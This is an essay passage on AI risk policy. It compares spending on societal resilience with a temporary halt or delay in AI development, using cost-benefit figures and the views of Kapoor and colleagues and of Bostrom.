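Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, prefer to spend on resilience, the ability to withstand harm. They think AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it "must become central".

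A resilient society can make vaccines quickly, fix software flaws before criminals exploit them, and keep hospitals and power grids running during an attack. These abilities lower both the chance of a catastrophe and the damage it would do, without delaying AI's benefits. In the worked example, a $1 trillion resilience programme would break even with a risk reduction of less than 0.02 percentage points, while the five-year halt would need a reduction more than a hundred times as large. Resilience would also help if an agreement failed or was never signed.

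If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations need decades to make use of the AI they already have, those organisations would lose less by waiting a few years for better models. Slow adoption therefore weakens both the argument that disaster is near and the argument that a halt is expensive.

The case for resilience is strongest for misuse and accidents. Resilience is much less certain to work against a superintelligence that can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that institutions limit what any system can do, however clever it is. That may be true of running a company or a hospital, but it is less true of hacking, because attackers don't need anyone's permission and open models can already turn published security fixes into working attacks.

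Governments could combine resilience measures with a short restriction. In the worked example, a one-year delay costs about $26 trillion and has to cut the risk by only 0.4 percentage points to justify that cost. A year might be enough to repair critical software or stockpile protective equipment before a new ability becomes widely available. Bostrom's model of safety tests suggests basing the length of the delay on the results, releasing a system quickly if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This works only if the government or company in charge is willing to wait when the tests go badly.
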